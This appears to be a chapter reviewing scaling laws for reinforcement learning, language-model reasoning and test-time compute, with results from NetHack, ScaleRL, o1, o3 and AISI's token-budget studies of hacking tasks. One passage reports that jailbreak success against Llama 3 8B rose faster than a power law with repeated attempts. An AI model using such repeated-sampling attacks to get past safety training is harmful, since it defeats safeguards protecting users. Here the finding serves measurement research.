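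In CoinRun, a game in which the agent either reaches a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as I^(−0.40) in the easy version and I^(−0.48) in the hard one. In the easy version, an efficient agent that succeeds 90% of the time should succeed about 96% of the time with ten times the compute. For Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo worked until the highest skill levels, where the trend bent, possibly because the models were nearing a ceiling.

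In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) got around the same problem by adapting Elo ratings to single-player games. They used these ratings instead of average return in StarPilot and in Craftax, a harder game. Their laws predicted performance, the best way to divide compute and the best hyperparameters for runs with up to about 100 times more compute than those the laws were fitted on. They then used the laws to train an agent that set a new record in Craftax. The extrapolation is much longer than most in reinforcement learning, but it covers only one algorithm and two games.

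### NetHack: a forecast and then the run

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, forecast how larger agents would perform before training them. Most of their agents learned by imitation, copying an expert's moves instead of learning from rewards. An imitation agent predicts the expert's next action, so its loss is much like a language model's, and the researchers could compare a forecast of loss with a forecast of return.

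The main test was NetHack, a difficult dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The expert was AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules. Tuyls and colleagues trained agents with 200,000 to 200 million parameters on budgets of up to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then chose the best model sizes for larger amounts of data. The extrapolation factors below approximate compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training samples.

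| Forecast | Parameters | Samples | Extrapolation factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 138 million | 40 billion | about 7 | Almost exactly as predicted |
| Return | 32 million | 40 billion | about 1.5 | Slightly better than predicted |
| Return | 45 million | 55 billion | about 3 | Slightly better than predicted |

Return was harder to predict than loss, even over shorter extrapolations. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that the learning rate may explain the difference. It stayed constant in the small runs but fell during the large ones. Keeping it constant let one small run supply results for several compute budgets. This resembles the mistake that Hoffmann and colleagues found in the 2020 language-model scaling laws. But if the loss run used the same falling schedule, its loss should also have been better than predicted.

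The best model size also depends on whether the target is loss or return. For the same 40 billion samples, the best model for loss was over four times as large as the best model for return. A developer who chose the size by loss would have used much more compute than one who followed the return forecast.

The best agent scored 7,784 in one standard role, compared with 4,504 for the next best method that learned only from recorded games. The expert, AutoAscend, averaged 17,274. The fitted curve for return levels off well below that score, so more compute alone wouldn't close the gap.

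One likely reason is that the agents had less information than AutoAscend, which keeps track of the whole game. The loss fell when agents could see more of the past, up to about 4,096 steps, and when they could see their inventory. The ceiling may therefore come from this set-up rather than from imitation in general. In the simpler Atari games, the curves reached the expert's score.

Tuyls and colleagues also trained NetHack agents by reinforcement learning and found that scores rose smoothly with compute. But they ran each setting only once and did not train a larger agent to test the trend.

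### Value-based methods

Value-based methods train an agent to estimate how much reward will follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. They have a reputation for scaling badly. The agent improves its estimates partly by comparing them with its own later estimates, so the targets it learns from keep changing.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) notes that enlarging the network can make reinforcement learning agents worse. It found that larger networks improved more reliably when they learned values through classification instead of predicting a single number. Whether performance falls at larger sizes therefore depends partly on the training objective.

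*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) attributes much of the unpredictability to hyperparameters, most importantly the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates the agent makes for each new piece of experience. The best value of each depends on the others. The paper fits rules for these dependencies and reports that using them makes performance predictable at larger amounts of data and compute. If this holds widely, some earlier failures to scale were due to poor tuning, which may also explain the apparent decline of Muon's advantage over AdamW.

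### Language models and the S-shaped curve

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studied how this scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training.

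They fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours. R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to some of the fitted values, the model progresses like this:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain |
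|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98.5% |

The difficulty of a forecast depends on the compute it starts from. Doubling the compute from C_mid adds 30% of the total gain, but doubling it from four times C_mid adds less than 5%. If the total gain were 0.4, doubling from four times C_mid would raise the pass rate by only 0.018, so a forecast of no change would look accurate.

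#### The 100,000-GPU-hour run

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to the end, a factor of 2. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, and extended it to 45,000, a factor of about 2.8. In their plots, both models followed the extended curves closely.

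The ceiling they estimated for the first run depended heavily on the type of curve:

| Curve | Results used in the fit | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a ceiling | 1,500–50,000 GPU-hours | 1.00 |
| Power law with a ceiling | 5,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 |
| S-shaped curve | 1,500–50,000 GPU-hours | 0.645 |
| S-shaped curve | 5,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 0.645 |

The pass rate actually levelled off near 0.65. The power law fails here because it has no early bend, a problem that also affected forecasts for image models. The two formulas become the same at high compute. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law only to later results, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, it gave the right ceiling, but a forecast that needs those results saves little compute.

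The comparison somewhat favors the S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues chose the curve partly because it worked well on this run, so the run isn't an independent test of it. Their fitting method also considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. That limit didn't affect an estimate of 0.645, but it could hide how uncertain the ceiling is in shorter runs. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they treat differences below 0.02 as too small to matter.

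#### Recipes that led early but finished lower

The ceiling matters most when a developer chooses between training recipes. In a made-up example, two recipes start from a pass rate of 0.20 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.65 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 0.48 to 0.46. The second catches up at 6,000 and leads from then on.

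Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. Small batches did better at first, but large ones reached a higher ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. In both cases, a developer who compared pass rates after a short run would have chosen the worse setting for a long one.

The researchers combined their preferred choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and compared it with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. ScaleRL had the highest estimated ceiling, at 0.61. The extended curves matched later results well for stable recipes, such as ScaleRL and MiniMax's. Other recipes levelled off early or got worse. The researchers' own starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when it was cutting off more than 10% of the model's answers for length. Like loss forecasts, these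 forecasts depend on training not breaking down.

Results at one model size can also mislead. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped Scout. A developer who tested the change only on the smaller model with the finished recipe might have dropped it.

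#### Extending a run or forecasting a larger model

The forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi used small models to predict the performance of a larger one that had not yet been trained. Khatri and colleagues used the first part of a run to predict the rest of the same run. This is easier because the model, the data, the hyperparameters and the random seed are already fixed. If the model happens to be unusually good, the early results reflect that, and so does the curve fitted to them.

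Forecasting by extending a run's curve also takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues used half of the final compute before they could make their main forecast, while the largest run behind OpenAI's loss forecast used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A forecast made halfway through a run can help a developer decide whether to continue it or which recipe to extend, but it can't show whether a larger model is worth training.

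The S-shaped curve applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and outperformed it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Neither result could have been predicted from the smaller model's curve. Khatri and colleagues left it to future work to find laws that cover model size, pretraining compute and the amount of reinforcement-learning data.

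A forecast of pass rate on similar problems may not hold for other tests either. In runs with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

#### A later test

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. On average, both explained over 99% of the variation in the early results. Their predictions at twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier.

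The paper points out that most runs end long before the curve flattens. Their early results are therefore little help in estimating the ceiling, just as small pretraining runs are little help in estimating the floor on loss. The simpler law doesn't require estimating a ceiling, but it must eventually fail because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

A straight line through the first two rows of the progress table for B = 2, with each doubling of compute as one step, predicts 80% of the total gain at twice C_mid, the same as the S-shaped curve. At four times C_mid, the line predicts 110% and the curve 94%. A test that only doubles the compute may therefore not show which law is right.

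Developers need forecasts that hold over larger increases in compute than that. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

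## Test-time compute

A developer can improve a trained model's answers by letting it use more computation on each question. Jones's Hex agents used the extra computation to search more positions per move. The two main ways for language models to use extra test-time compute are to reason for longer before answering and to make many separate attempts at the same question.

When a model attempts each problem many times, its score depends on how the final answer is chosen. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, the score equals coverage, which is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Without a checker, the system may choose a wrong attempt even when it has produced a correct one, so the score can stop rising long before coverage does.

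### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against test-time compute. The plot shows accuracy on a single attempt, so the extra compute goes to longer reasoning rather than repeated attempts. Accuracy climbs steadily, but the compute axis is logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that steady gains on such a chart require exponentially more compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added 20 percentage points, going from 40% to 80% would take 100 times the compute.

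ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, described the trend as log-linear and asked how far it would continue. OpenAI gave no fitted formula and did not extrapolate the trend. It could not have continued for long, because o1 already averaged 74% at its highest setting and scores cannot exceed 100%.

OpenAI also tested repeated attempts on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

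| Method | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% | 77.3% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 83% | 78.0% |
| Best of 1,000 answers, chosen by a learned scoring function | 93% | Not reported |

Voting among 64 of o1's answers added 9 points on AIME but less than 1 on GPQA Diamond, where it slightly lowered the biology score. A vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one, so o1 probably tended to repeat the same wrong answers on GPQA Diamond.

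Results from a version of o1 with further training in programming show how much the choice of answer can matter. The model scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Submitting at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It could therefore write much better programs than the system selected within 50 submissions.

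In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, o1's successor, on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much compute. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both cases, so the comparison shows the effect of more attempts, not longer reasoning. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked, so it isn't clear how the system chose among its attempts.

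Two scores are too few to determine where the curve was heading. If another 172-fold increase in compute added the same number of points, o3 would reach 99%. If it again cut the failure rate by about half, o3 would reach 94%. On 400 public puzzles, o3 failed about 9% at the larger budget. Later results can't extend the curve, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

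### Thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage over far more attempts, using open models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. These are some of their results:

| Model | Task | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
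| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (fixing software bugs) | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

They fitted the curve

coverage = exp(a·k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants. OpenAI's law for GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval has the same form, with training compute in place of k. The curve fitted most of the results but was noticeably off for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

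Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes but lay at different points along the logarithmic axis of attempts. If a small model needs 50 times as many attempts to go from 20% to 60% coverage, a larger one should need a similar multiple. A developer could use this to forecast a large model's curve from a small one's. Brown and colleagues saw the pattern in finished curves but did not test it as a forecast.

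They also tried to pick the right answer on MATH without a checker, using majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts, or several hundred according to the paper's abstract. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by more than 15 points, while the best method's score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

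Taking more attempts makes a majority vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, but it doesn't change which answer is most common. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the right answer may win a vote over 10 attempts by luck, but it will almost never win over 10,000.

The flattening therefore doesn't mean that the model has run out of correct answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that reached correct answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems and judged over 90% sound, so there were real differences in quality for a better checker to detect.

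### Why the average curve bends

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts at a problem fail falls exponentially with k, but average coverage over a whole benchmark usually improves much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard problems.

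Suppose a model solves half the problems in a benchmark with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.001. The last two columns show forecasts from the first two averages, using a straight line against the logarithm of attempts and the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted:

| Attempts | Easier half | Harder half | Average | Straight line | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
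| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 66% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 82% | 89% | 86% |

Both forecasts are too high because nearly all the early progress comes from the easier half, which can add little more after 100 attempts. The straight line also passes 100% before 10,000 attempts.

The shape of the coverage curve depends on the mix of problems. If success probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 20 to 25 points, so coverage plotted against the logarithm of attempts is almost a straight line until few hard problems are left. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0, the negative logarithm of average coverage eventually falls as k^(−b),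 where k is the number of attempts. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share of unsolved problems once coverage is high.

Their explanation also accounts for an exception. In a study of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Every harmful request in the test succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average.

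A forecaster can therefore estimate the distribution of problem difficulties first and calculate the average from it. Schaeffer and colleagues count the successes on each problem, fit a distribution to the success probabilities, and then simulate coverage at any number of attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the average, which meant it needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. On real data, they compared the two methods using all the available attempts and found similar exponents, but this comparison didn't test either method's forecasts.

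The hardest problems remain the main source of uncertainty. In the example above, a forecaster who made 10 attempts at each of 100 problems would make 500 attempts on the harder half. There is a 61% chance that none of them would succeed. If none did, the harder problems would look impossible, and coverage would seem likely to stop at 50%. A forecaster who fits a distribution fills this gap in the data by assuming the distribution's shape.

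### Where to spend the compute

The curve also depends on how the system divides its compute. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that the best method varied with question difficulty. Adapting the method to each question was over four times as efficient as best-of-N, which generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. On questions it sometimes solved, a smaller model with extra test-time compute could also beat a model 14 times larger at equal total compute.

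A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found that the best strategy also depends on the model and on the reward model that guides it. With a suitable strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. So a test-time curve measured with one model, reward model and strategy may poorly predict the results of another combination, even on the same questions.

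### When longer reasoning stops helping

The 2025 paper "s1: Simple test-time scaling" tested longer reasoning in s1-32B, an open reasoning model. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the researchers blocked it from stopping and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose at first and then flattened. The method may explain some of the flattening, because forcing a model to continue doesn't train it to use the extra time well.

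Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple questions surrounded by irrelevant information. In one type, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added unrelated statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had, which was always two.

The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, the model was asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural version, the model answered each question five times, and its shorter answers were compared with its longer ones.

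- Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% in both versions.
- DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% in the natural version with five distracting statements, but not in the controlled version.
- OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the distractions were pieces of computer code, its accuracy rose with requested reasoning.

The controlled version is stronger evidence that length itself causes errors. In the natural version, an answer may be long because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

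Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the problem, so the results don't show how common it is. With longer reasoning, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, and declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse. In another of the new tasks, predicting grades, longer reasoning led models to rely on misleading information, but a few worked examples largely corrected this.

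Training can also change the direction of the curve. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that before training, an audio model's performance collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and that after standard reinforcement learning, longer reasoning gave no clear benefit. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy climbed to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. A forecast that treated the original decline as a limit of audio models would have been wrong.

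### Token budgets in 2026

By 2026, evaluators were testing agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. A token budget limits how much an agent can read and write in total during a run, so a larger budget can allow longer reasoning, more actions or more attempts to submit an answer.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published with the company Irregular in March 2026, found that some earlier plateaus did not hold for newer models. On hacking tasks, older models gained less from large token budgets, while models released since November 2025 continued to improve up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

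The two organisations could not measure how much of the change came from the models and how much from the software that managed their work. They also noted that results from METR, which tests AI agents, suggested the trend might not hold for all software engineering.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the AISI work to other subjects. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

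| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

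On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the gain looks small because the budget rose by only 37%. Scores were still rising nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

The clearest difference between generations was on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier while newer ones generally continued to improve. But McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, with five runs per problem in each condition. They counted a curve as flat if its gain over the last doubling of the budget was equivalent to less than 1 point per tenfold increase. One more solution among the 60 runs would give a rate of about 5.5 points, so the evidence that the newer models had not levelled off could rest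 on very few solutions.

Measured progress can depend heavily on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The fitted trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Comparing an old model at a small budget with a new one at a large budget would overstate the improvement between the models.

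In other tests, models that used more tokens or money did not always score higher. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 using 34.5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending. On a test of defensive security work, however, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals. These comparisons between models can't show whether the weaker model would improve with a larger budget. Testing that requires plotting each model's score against its budget.

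Compute also has to be measured the same way. Some researchers count the stored text that an agent rereads at every step, and others don't. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that for very long runs this choice shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Two studies' slopes may therefore be comparable even if their compute budgets aren't.

### What a plateau means

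A curve can flatten because models already solve nearly every problem in the benchmark. In tests by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 GSM8K problems within 10,000 attempts. The answer key was wrong for the remaining problem, and the smaller 8-billion-parameter model sometimes got credit for matching the wrong answer. On harder tasks, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its hacking suite, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The longest task takes a person 12 hours. If AISI had not added longer ones by the time of its later analysis, the 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite.

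An imperfect checker can also lower or inflate scores. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had tests that rejected some of the solutions listed as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. Repeated attempts magnify such faults. If a faulty test accepts a wrong program 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 wrong programs will pass. Removing the affected problems made little difference to the study's overall results.

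McFadyen and colleagues tested the value of a perfect checker by telling models in some runs whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the runs without feedback benefited from the scoring, because the main curves use the best submission a model made. A user without a checker would have to take the first or last submission. Scoring only that one lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

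Time limits can create another false plateau. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared Codex and Terminus-2, two programs for running agents, on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's models did much better with Codex at the default time limit, largely because Terminus-2 was slower. Most of the gap disappeared when the tasks had more time.

A real limit is harder to establish. None of the Pythia models solved a CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, even though coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is good evidence of a practical limit, which may exist because their training data contained little code. But after 10,000 failures on a problem, the chance of success could still be as high as about 0.03% per attempt. The result is also weak evidence about other models. On The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and the newer Mythos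 Preview at a high one.

### Curves used as forecasts

None of the main test-time curves began as a forecast of results at a larger budget. OpenAI and ARC Prize published finished results for o1 and o3, and Brown and colleagues fitted their formula to attempts they had already made. Schaeffer and colleagues came closest by hiding part of their data and predicting the exponent, but that data was artificial. AISI says it is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but lists as an open question whether this can work.

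AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for a task grow as a power of the time a person would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A forecaster could start from this relation to estimate which tasks a larger token budget would let an agent complete. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, but these figures grow faster than the fitted law allows. Starting from 10,000 tokens for a one-minute task, an exponent of 1 gives only 24 million for a 40-hour week. AISI has tested the relation only on hacking and software tasks, and the scatter around it is large, so it can't yet support a precise budget for week-long work.
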